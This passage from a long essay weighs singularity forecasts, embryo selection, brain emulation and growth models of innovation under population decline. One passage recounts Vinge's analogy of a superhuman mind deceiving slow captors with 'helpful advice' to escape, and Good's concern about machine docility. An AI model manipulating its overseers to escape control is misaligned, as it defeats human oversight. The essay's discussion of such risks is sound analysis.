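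Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final rate, the twenty-first century would contain 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) years of progress at the pace of 2000, or about 20,000 years. The same method gives about 20 years for the twentieth century. Almost all of the twenty-first century's progress would come in its last few decades, so the total depends heavily on whether the doubling continues until 2100.

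Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as engineers approach its limits. He claims that when one technology stalls, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and a new one takes over. His main example is computing power per dollar, which he traced from 1900 through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, each continuing the trend after the one before it slowed.

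Kurzweil derived two dates from these trends. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He treats passing this test as proof of human-level AI. He also predicted that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He kept both dates in a 2024 book.

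The law leaves out how many people it takes to keep a trend going. Chip companies, for example, kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing their research effort. New technologies take over because people develop them, often over decades, and someone has to pay for that work before the old technology fails. The smooth curve in Kurzweil's charts may therefore reflect a growing research workforce as much as any property of technology. If the workforce stops growing, the trend continues only if computers do enough of the research, and the law was supposed to predict that they would.

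Kurzweil also expected three-dimensional molecular computing to replace flat silicon chips around 2020. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but in 2026 the leading AI chips are still made of silicon. Computing has kept improving largely through specialised parallel processors, which supports his general claim of continued progress better than his forecast about molecular computing.

### Modis and the shape of the curve

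Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. The usual equation for an S-curve is:

x′ = k · x · (1 − x/L)

Here x is the level of the technology, x′ is its yearly increase, L is its ceiling and k is its initial growth rate. The percentage growth rate is 1% below k when x is 1% of the ceiling, 10% below k at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% below k at half the ceiling. Measurements are rarely good enough to detect a 1% difference, so the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

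After the halfway point, the yearly increase falls along a path that mirrors its earlier rise. Nova (2005) reports in *A dark age of Innovation* that Modis therefore expects a long, slow decline in the pace of change, rather than a singularity or a collapse.

Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve begins when the old one ends. But a chain of S-curves can also flatten if each new technology adds less than the last or takes longer to arrive. Modis has to assume that technology as a whole has a ceiling close enough to matter, and the S-curve equation doesn't support that assumption.

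World population is a good example of a growth trend that slowed. Thorstad notes that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to its growth that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion, with a falling growth rate.

### Huebner's claim that innovation had already peaked

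In the year Kurzweil published his book, Huebner (2005), a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* compares two models, one in which technology grows exponentially without limit and one in which it approaches an economic limit. The model with a limit fitted his data better.

According to The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), he took 7,200 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and compared their number with world population at the time. The number of innovations per person peaked in 1873. He also divided the number of US patents in each decade by the country's population, and that figure peaked in 1915.

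Huebner called the limit economic because many things are physically possible but not worth their cost. According to Dienekes (2005), a blogger who summarised the paper, Huebner also left open another explanation, that the human mind may be close to the limit of what it can discover. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit when he wrote, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. On these figures, the part still to be discovered shrinks by a little over 3% a year. He also projected that the rate of innovation per person would fall to its medieval level by 2024.

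Huebner divides the number of innovations by world population, which grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so a constant number of innovations each year would appear as a fall of nearly 80%. Even at the medieval rate per person, the world of 2024 would produce about thirty times as many innovations a year as the medieval world did, because it has about thirty times as many people. Huebner's measure is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology is advancing. It matters more once population stops growing, because a fall in innovations per person would then mean a fall in the total.

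Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of innovations was arbitrary. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, only some of which had grown exponentially. Huebner's list also makes recent years look less innovative than they were, because historians often need decades to recognise which innovations were important. But Kurzweil relied on lists of events too, plotting milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to show that they were coming faster and faster. Since one list shows acceleration and the other shows decline, the choice of events probably explains much of the difference.

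The futurist John Smart, who shared Kurzweil's expectation of a singularity, accepted that there might be a real decline in innovation. In a review quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter (2005), he suggested that innovation by people may level off as incomes rise, much as population growth does, because technology has already met more of their needs. On this view, the decline occurs because people are becoming less interested in invention, not because ideas are running out. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the steep growth in research effort since the 1930s.

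The patent data had already begun to contradict Huebner. According to *Creative Accounting*, in the magazine *Reason*, the rate per person fell to half its 1915 peak by 1985 but had recovered to 75% of it by 1999. A model in which innovation only declines after its peak can't explain this recovery, which continued after 1999. In 1915 the US patent office granted about 43 patents per 100,000 people. In 2019 it granted about 50 per 100,000 to US-based inventors alone. Changes in law and corporate strategy account for some of the rise, but also for some of the earlier fall.

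### Explosion, break or merger

These authors also disagree about what would follow. Good expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, after which nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the change. In his 1965 paper, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

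Vinge did not think people could rely on a superhuman machine to be docile. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over what felt to them like years, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this only a "weak" kind of superhuman intelligence, since it is a human mind running faster. A dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight, and he expected a similar gap between people and a "strong" superhuman mind. He therefore offered only analogies for the "Post-Human era", mostly drawn from how people treat animals. He considered human extinction possible, and thought that developments once expected to take a million years might arrive within a century.

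Kurzweil describes the years after 2045 in much more detail, because he thinks people will take part in them. Tiny devices in the brain would connect it to computers, and the non-biological part of each person's mind would grow until it did nearly all the thinking. Human researchers would become part of the new system, so they would not become obsolete in the way Good imagined. But if Vinge is right that old models stop working at the singularity, we can learn very little about what follows by extending a trend through that point. Kurzweil's forecast also depends on the connection to the brain improving as fast as the computers do, or people will hold back any system that includes them.

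### The forecasts in late 2026

| Author | Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | Singularity | By 2021 | Wrong; he later withdrew it |
| Huebner | Innovation per person at medieval level | 2024 | Patents contradict it; nobody has checked the list of innovations |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
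| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | A billion times human intelligence | 2045 | Open |

Good's argument starts from a machine that no one has yet built, so his missed date is not strong evidence against it. The missed date does suggest that he badly underestimated how hard it would be to build such a machine. In 2010, Chalmers drew a cautious lesson from such failures, writing that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. AI has since advanced faster than his remark suggested, and his forecast, which runs to 2040, now looks less safe.

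Whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true depends a good deal on the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews. Passing even that would show that a machine can hold a convincing conversation, but not that it can do nearly all the work people do. AI systems in 2026 beat most experts on many examinations and mathematical problems, but people still choose the research questions and step in when longer projects go wrong.

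Vinge's forecast window closes in 2030, about four years from now. His first route, a superhuman computer, is specific enough to judge then, but his network route may never be possible to judge because he gave no test for whether a network has woken up. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has a similar problem, because there is no unit for measuring a billion times human intelligence.

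## Enhanced human researchers and emulated brains

Vinge listed biological improvement of the human brain as one of four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Research capacity could also grow without today's kind of AI if parents chose embryos likely to become more capable people, or if engineers copied existing researchers' brains into computers. Companies already sell embryo selection, but any effect on research would take decades to appear. Copied brains could start work at once, but nobody has yet accurately copied even a worm's nervous system.

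### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and doctors usually transfer one at a time. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest score.

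The gain from choosing among embryos depends on how much they differ. IQ has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population because they share the same two parents. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, the genetic standard deviation among siblings is √(½ × ½ × 15²), or 7.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points.

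| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection than the one before. Couples rarely get more than ten embryos from a round of IVF, so larger gains would require a new way of making eggs.

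These figures also assume a score that captures every genetic difference between the embryos. With a real score, the gain is roughly:

gain = i · s · √R²

Here s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points, R² is the share of the variance among siblings that the score explains, and i is 1.54 for ten embryos. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev takes 14% as the most a score could explain, which gives a gain of about 6 IQ points. He estimates that the scores then available explained 4.9%, which gives a gain of between 3 and 4 points. The Scientist reported a similar result from Shai Carmi's group in 2019, about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. Carmi's group also studied height in 28 large families, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven.

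Polygenic scores usually look more predictive when researchers compare people from different families, because parents pass on a home and an education along with their genes, and a score can partly reflect that home and education. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025) found that people three standard deviations above the average score did one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes. Embryos from one couple differ much less in their scores, and they would grow up in the same home.

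Newer polygenic scores may better predict differences between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports evidence of direct genetic effects from tests of a new score on two groups of siblings. But the score is part of a commercial product, and its developers have not published everything other scientists would need to rebuild it.

Parents also lose part of the gain when the best embryo fails to implant or the pregnancy miscarries. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score of 2016 could add about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 after the usual losses in IVF. *PEStimate* (2026), a model of embryo screening for disease, shows that earlier models overstated the benefits of such screening by ignoring failed implantation.

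Companies are selling polygenic embryo selection anyway. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with polygenic scores in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) notes that parents can already pay for help in choosing an "intelligent" embryo and expects demand to grow despite the uncertainty. Scientists have not agreed how accurate a score should be before anyone uses it to choose embryos, according to a commentary in Live Science (2026).

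### The wait for a new generation

A child whose parents choose an embryo today will be born in 2027 and could begin research at 25 to 30, between 2052 and 2057. If those children select embryos at around 30, the second generation will start research in the 2080s.

A small rise in a group's average IQ greatly increases its share of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Raising the average by 3 points would nearly double that share, and raising it by 11.5 points would multiply it by about nine. However, IVF accounts for only about one in forty American births. If all IVF parents selected embryos and their children gained an average of 3 points, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 2%. Even if research effort rose by the same 2%, which is a generous assumption, this would offset only about five months of declining research productivity,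 because the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

If everyone used a perfect score, the effect would be far larger, but people born earlier would still hold most research jobs for decades. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

They saw more potential in *iterated embryo selection*, which would fit many generations into a few years. Laboratory staff would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. The sperm and eggs would take six months or less to mature, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that quotes the proposal. At that pace, five rounds would take about two and a half years, and only the final embryos would become children.

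According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has reported a human birth. Branwen thought the method was more than ten years away and that developing the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. The children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them. A genetic score developed on ordinary people also might not work on embryos far outside the normal range. If the method were ready in 2035, the first of these children would begin research in the 2060s.

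### Copying a trained brain

*Whole brain emulation* avoids the long wait for education, because engineers would copy someone who is already trained. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan with three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. This destroys the brain, so the original person must already be dead or die in the process.
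2. Translation. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections, called synapses, and turns the images into a model in which every cell and synapse has the right properties.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the model, with a real or virtual body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as the person's behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

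Sandberg and Bostrom thought the scan would need to show details about 5 nanometres across, in slices about 50 nanometres thick. The computing power needed depends on how much biology the model has to include. They estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple neurons that fire in pulses, 10²² for a model of the electrical behaviour within each cell, and 10²⁵ if the cell's chemistry matters too. They expected $1 million to buy that much computing power by 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively. The largest AI data centres now far exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second but fall short of 10²².

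Scanning has much further to go. The table gives the position in September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, with approximate numbers of neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped in enough detail to see synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brain maps, checked by people |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way |
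| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, so the true cost today would probably be higher. Even if the cost per neuron fell a thousandfold from $100, the first human map would cost nearly $9 billion.

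Images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression methods might reduce that to around 20 million drives. Running a model of the brain looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple mouse model needs 1–2 terabytes of memory, several times what the largest AI chip held in 2025. If memory scales with the number of neurons, a human model would need 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, though moving data between them quickly enough would be difficult.

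The hardest problem may be finding out what each neuron does. Researchers published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later they still cannot use it to predict all of the worm's behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not much about how strongly they affect one another or how chemical signals change them. Measuring this requires recordings from a living brain. Scientists have recorded from about half of the worm's neurons at once, but only about 1% of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to infer function from structure in small animals, where researchers can check the results, and then applying the method to mammals.

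By one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up considerably. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated different rates of progress in scanning, computing and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of success before 2064, provided that emulation is possible.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

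In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes what might happen if emulations became cheap. An "em" is an emulated person who can work, learn and make copies of themselves. Employers would copy the few hundred most productive people many times, and competition would push wages down to the cost of running an em. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human. To do a short task, an em could make a copy that worked for a few hours and then ended or retired. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living from work, though those who owned property or shares could become very rich.

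Hanson expects an economy of emulated workers to double about once a month. Today factories can make machines quickly, but it takes decades to raise and train the people who run them. Emulation would let firms produce workers as quickly as they make computers. He also extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and 67 with industry. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

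Emulated researchers could greatly speed up research. If their number doubled every month, and the returns to research effort, r, were one third, technology would double every three months. Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though a fast emulation would experience that as more than a thousand years.

Two past changes are very little evidence for the size of a third. Weak links could also slow the economy in Hanson's account, because ems would have to wait for new factories, as would the fast designers in Yudkowsky's calculation. Research that depends on growing crops or following patients would speed up least. Monthly doubling requires nearly every part of the economy, including mining and power generation, to speed up together.

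Other critics question the society Hanson describes. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argues that owners would choose ems so docile that they would in effect be slaves. Governments might also ban or limit copying people, especially if voters expected to lose their jobs. Hanson assumes competition would usually overcome such limits, but that seems less certain if only a few countries could make ems.

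The most serious objection is that human-level AI may arrive before brain emulation. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, AI would need two to four centuries, which would leave plenty of time for emulation. Progress since 2016 has been much faster than those answers implied. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also warned that partial knowledge of the brain could help engineers build brain-like AI before anyone completed an emulation.

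### If AI were delayed

Benjamin Todd's window for AI to take over enough research ends in 2032, about twenty years before children selected today could start work. Even if AI took a decade longer, it would still come first. Emulation has no such fixed delay, but nothing in the mapping of mammalian brains suggests that it will arrive by the 2030s. AI also helps to trace neurons in brain scans, so faster AI progress would probably make emulation arrive sooner, but still after AI.

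More capable people could still matter if a few research tasks that only humans could do continued to limit overall progress. Embryo selection would help only if this were still the case in the 2050s.

A long halt in AI development is the clearest case in which either technology could come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now favours such a halt, has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent. Ten years would be far too short for embryo selection. A fifty-year halt would give the first selected generation time to reach senior positions and would cover the decades in which Hanson expects the innovation pause to begin.

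The effect of a halt on emulation would depend heavily on its terms. If governments enforced it by limiting large computing clusters, they would also restrict the machines needed to process brain scans and run the emulations. Even without such limits, they might ban emulations, since a thousand fast copies of a brilliant AI researcher could restart the work the halt was meant to prevent. Embryo selection needs very little computing power and could continue under almost any halt.

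## Machine-made ideas before world population falls: Jones and Hanson

A fifty-year halt in AI development would last into the period when world population may be shrinking. Charles Jones and Robin Hanson have each calculated how much more technology a shrinking population could produce without help from machines, and both find that the amount is limited, however many centuries the decline lasts. The economics writer James Pethokoukis calls it an amazing coincidence that smart machines are advancing just as humanity stops replacing itself. Whether the machines arrive in time depends partly on when population peaks, and demographers' estimates of that date differ by about thirty years.

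### When world population may peak

A population stays the same size in the long run if women have about 2.1 children on average, which demographers call the replacement rate. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson interviews the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who believes the world fell below this rate in about 2023. Population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after that, because the large generations born in the 1950s and 1960s are still alive. Fernández-Villaverde expects world population to start falling in 2055.

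In its 2024 projections, the UN puts the peak much later, in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion people. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, projected a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064. Fernández-Villaverde says his own path nearly matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, so he and the UN differ only slightly about fertility, but small differences add up over half a century.

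Fernández-Villaverde suspects that the UN finds it hard to change its message after sixty years of warning about overpopulation. This is a guess about motives, but the UN has made some large overestimates. It predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and there were 230,000. In 2019 it expected world population to stop growing only around 2100, and its long-range forecasts have since moved towards his. However, he admits that the data for parts of sub-Saharan Africa are poor, and fertility there will largely decide when world population peaks.

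### Jones's Empty Planet

Economists long assumed that world population would level off at eight or ten billion. Jones points out that nothing in a family's decision makes an average of two children special. If rich countries have settled below replacement, the rest of the world may do the same. He therefore took the standard models of growth and changed a single assumption, making population shrink at a constant rate η (eta):

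N = N0 · e^(−ηt)

Here N is population and N0 is its starting level. Everyone in the model contributes a little to research, so N takes the place of research effort, S, in the idea production function. Moving all the terms in A to the left gives:

A^(β−1) · A′ = θ · N0^λ · e^(−ληt)

We can now add up both sides from today to time t. Today's growth rate, g0, equals θ · N0^λ · A0^(−β), so the result simplifies to:

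(A/A0)^β = 1 + (β · g0 / (λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))

The exponential term shrinks towards zero as time passes. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling, A*:

A*/A0 = (1 + β · g0 / (λη))^(1/β)

With λ = 1, β = 3, g0 = 1.3% and a population shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is 1.7 times today's level (the cube root of 4.9). Income per person rises in the same proportion and then stops growing. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

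A workforce of constant size would also reach 1.7 times today's technology, but in exactly a century, because a population that shrinks by 1% a year does as much work over its entire future as the starting population would do in 100 years. The shrinking population would make half of its remaining gain in the first 47 years.

Jones's own examples start from growth of 1% a year and end with incomes 60–90% higher than today's. He says it would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to that ceiling, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year, while his income figures assume it shrinks by 1%. With a 1% decline, the formula gives 49 to 73 years.

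A slower population decline or ideas that were easier to find would raise the ceiling on technology but not remove it. If population shrank by 0.5% a year in the first example, technology would reach about 2.1 times today's level. If population shrank at the original rate but ideas were not getting harder to find (β = 0), technology would reach 3.7 times today's level. The dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore matters a good deal for how rich people become, but progress stops in either case.

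These figures assume that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years. Kremer doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole, and a society with printed books and digital archives seems much less likely to lose knowledge than a small population that passed on skills by word of mouth.

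### When a change of policy comes too late

Governments could try to raise fertility before technology reaches its ceiling. Jones extended the model to ask when this would work, and found that it fails if a society waits too long.

In the extended model, parents decide how much of their time to spend raising children. They value their children for their own sake but ignore the chance that a child will have an idea that benefits everyone. Families therefore have fewer children than would be best for themselves and their descendants. Jones chose parameter values that make population fall by 0.5% a year when parents spend an eighth of their time on children. On the best path, population would grow by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43% a year, both indefinitely.

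Whether that path is still the best one depends on how much knowledge a society has for each person. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, one more child's ideas add a smaller percentage to the total, but raising the child takes as much of the parents' time as before. In Jones's example, once productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year, even a government that counted the full value of new ideas would eventually let the population shrink.

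"Too late" here means that higher fertility, though still possible, is no longer worth the sacrifice to the people making it. The deadline is also very distant, since in this example productivity growth would take about 240 years to fall from 1% to 0.1%. The best path requires people to spend 46% of their time raising children, nearly four times as much as they do now. No government has come close to persuading people to do this, so the political obstacles would probably matter long before the economic ones. Jones describes the paper as a study of a neglected possibility, not a forecast.

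### Letting machines produce ideas

Jones also worked with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, on a 2017 model that leads to nearly the opposite future. The two Joneses presented the rival futures one after the other in *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a webinar from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford.

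Benjamin Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. Machines took over harvesting sugar beet, and electronic computers replaced the women who did NASA's calculations by hand. He described three ways growth could respond as machines take over more tasks.

Growth stays steady if people keep automating tasks but never automate all of them. Machines make the automated tasks so cheap that spending on them shrinks as a share of the economy, and most income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. In one of the team's simulations, machines take over almost every task over five centuries, but the growth rate hardly changes.

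Faster growth becomes possible once machines can do all the work of producing goods. Output is then the level of technology multiplied by the stock of machines, K. If people invest a constant share s of output in new machines, and we ignore wear, the stock grows at the rate:

K′/K = s · A

Each improvement in technology now raises the growth rate permanently. If A grows by 1.3% a year, it doubles every 53 years, and so does the rate at which machines multiply. The growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite.

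Fully automating research can lead to explosive growth, in which technology becomes infinite at a finite date. If the stock of research machines grows in step with technology, this happens only if r is above 1, the same condition as for software researchers. Technology then becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) · g0) years, which is about 154 years if λ − β is 0.5 and g0 is 1.3%. With the economy-wide values of λ = 1 and β = 3, r is only one third.

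Philip Trammell, an economist who commented on both papers, concluded that research machines would then raise the growth rate once, without causing an explosion. But if machines also did all the work of making more machines, the stock of machines would grow faster and faster, eventually outweighing even a β of 3, unless energy, materials or workers for some task only people can do ran short first.

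Rachael Ngai, an economist who also took part, doubted that machines would replace researchers before population growth ended. She argued that AI still depended heavily on human thought, and noted that the number of published papers on AI had increased by 300% between 2010 and 2019. She also cited a test of software that had to recognise what people were doing in videos. It did well on Zumba dancing but was right less than 10% of the time about people drinking coffee, with little improvement in a decade. That example is now outdated, because general-purpose AI models can describe everyday scenes such as someone drinking coffee.

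Trammell pointed out that the two models interact. Under the Empty Planet result, technology stops advancing at a level that depends on policy, so a little more research funding or slightly higher fertility could make the difference between reaching AI and falling just short. In the earlier example, if AI that can do research requires general technology to be 1.6 times as advanced as today, a constant population would get there in 79 years and one shrinking by 1% a year in 158. If the requirement were only slightly higher, at 1.8 times, the constant population would need 124 years and the shrinking one would never get there.

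The example treats AI as a product of technology in general. But AI is one small field, so it can keep adding people and money for decades while the total workforce shrinks. Charles Jones ended the webinar by asking whether AI will come soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet, and said the answer was by no means obvious.

### Hanson's estimate of the innovation left

In his blog post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson estimates how much time is left. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, and he infers from this that the advantages of a richer and more knowledgeable world have offset the fishing-out effect. If the economy shrank to a tenth of its peak, he expects it would find at most a tenth as many innovations a year.

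A reader objected that this describes a slowdown, whereas Hanson had said that innovation would grind to a halt. Hanson later replied that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity. The latest period makes up a substantial share of that activity when the economy is growing, but its share falls towards zero when the economy is shrinking, and so does the percentage it adds to total innovation.

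On Overcoming Bias, he turns this idea into a formula by comparing two economies of the same size. One grows forever and doubles every D years, while the other shrinks forever and halves every H years. If both start at size 1, the shrinking economy's output over its whole future is:

H / ln 2

The growing economy's output over its first T years is:

(D / ln 2) · (2^(T/D) − 1)

Setting these equal gives the number of years in which the growing economy produces as much as the shrinking one ever will:

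T = D · log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson assumed that the world economy would grow at its usual rate for another 30 years and then shrink as fast as population, so his estimate is 30 + T. D is about 23.9 years, the world economy's doubling time since 1980. He considered three fertility levels for H, assuming 30-year generations.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation after the peak | Total, including the 30 years before it |
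|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |

His highest fertility rate is slightly wrong. His other two cases imply a replacement rate of 2.1. With that rate, population would halve every 120 years at a fertility of about 1.77. At a fertility of 1.68, it would halve every 93 years, and the total would be 85 years' worth.

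A year's worth of innovation is what the world would achieve in a year if it kept growing as it does now. Hanson matched the middle estimate to 2097, which implies that he wrote in about 2024. In the shrinking economy, the same innovation would take centuries.

The estimate depends more on when population peaks than on how fast the economy has grown. The economy has doubled about every 20 years since 1961, and using that figure lowers the middle estimate only from 73 years to 70. If population peaks in 2055, Hanson's figure of 30 years is about right. If it peaks in the 2080s, as the UN projects, that figure becomes about 60 years and the middle estimate rises to 103, slightly above his upper limit of a century.

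The economy might also keep growing for a while after population peaks, because output per person would still be rising. In Jones's model, with β at 3 and growth starting at 1.3%, total output peaks six years after population starts to fall by 1% a year, or 33 years after it starts to fall by 0.5% a year. Hanson recognises that the two peaks may come at different times but doubts that the gap changes his answer much. If population declines slowly, the gap could add a few decades.

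### Why the two calculations differ

Hanson's formula looks very different from Jones's, but with λ at 1 they are the same. If research effort grew at a rate n before the peak, technology was growing at n/β. Putting this into Jones's formula gives a ceiling of:

A*/A0 = (1 + n/η)^(1/β)

At the old growth rate, technology would take ln(1 + n/η)/n years to reach this level. Since n is ln 2/D and η is ln 2/H, that is exactly D · log2(1 + H/D). This formula doesn't include β, so Hanson can estimate the years of innovation left without knowing how fast ideas are getting harder to find. He would need β to estimate how advanced the technology would be at the end.

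In the example with a ceiling of 1.7, Jones's formula gives 41 years' worth of progress after the peak, close to Hanson's middle figure of 43. The two results are less independent than they seem, because Hanson took the idea from standard growth theory, as he says in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*.

Jones and Hanson differ mainly in what they count as research effort, which is people for Jones and the whole economy for Hanson. On Jones's assumption, robots that did all the farming and manufacturing would raise the ceiling only if they freed people for research or did research themselves. Hanson thinks innovation comes from economic activity of every kind, so on his view the robots would help simply by keeping the economy large.

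Hanson also expects the economy to eventually shrink faster than the population. Many modern products are cheap only because firms spread large fixed costs over many customers. With fewer customers, firms would return to simpler methods that cost more per unit, and would patch up complicated systems they now replace. Jones leaves this effect out of his model, so living standards never fall in it.

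### The pause and who inherits the world

In Hanson's formula, the economy shrinks forever, but he does not expect people to die out. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he describes an innovation pause that begins in about 40 years and lasts several centuries. During the pause, small groups that have many children and keep apart from the wider culture, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, would grow until they made up most of humanity. They would suffer little from the pause because they already resist much innovation. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

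By Hanson's reasoning, even after population started to grow again, innovation would stay slow until the economy had returned to its former size, and longer if people had lost the habit of innovating. He expects the new majority to abandon many values and technologies that people now care about.

His "several centuries" is consistent with the current growth of the Amish. There are about 400,000 of them, and their numbers have doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach four billion in about 270 years, but they would have to maintain their birth rate and their distance from everyone else throughout. Fertility in Guatemala fell from about 3.9 children per woman to below 2 in twenty years, according to Thompson's interview with Fernández-Villaverde. The Amish have resisted such changes far better than most groups, but they buy land, medicine and tools from the society around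 them. It is hard to know how they would live, or how many children they would have, if that society had mostly disappeared.

Hanson thinks governments could prevent the pause by paying parents enough, borrowing the money against the taxes the children would later pay. He doubts they will, because large families would conflict with long schooling, late marriage and careers for women, and he expects political leaders to defend those things. Ngai is also sceptical about childcare subsidies and maternity leave, but she sees more promise in services that take over housework, since women still do about three times as much of it as men.

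### Better institutions and unused talent

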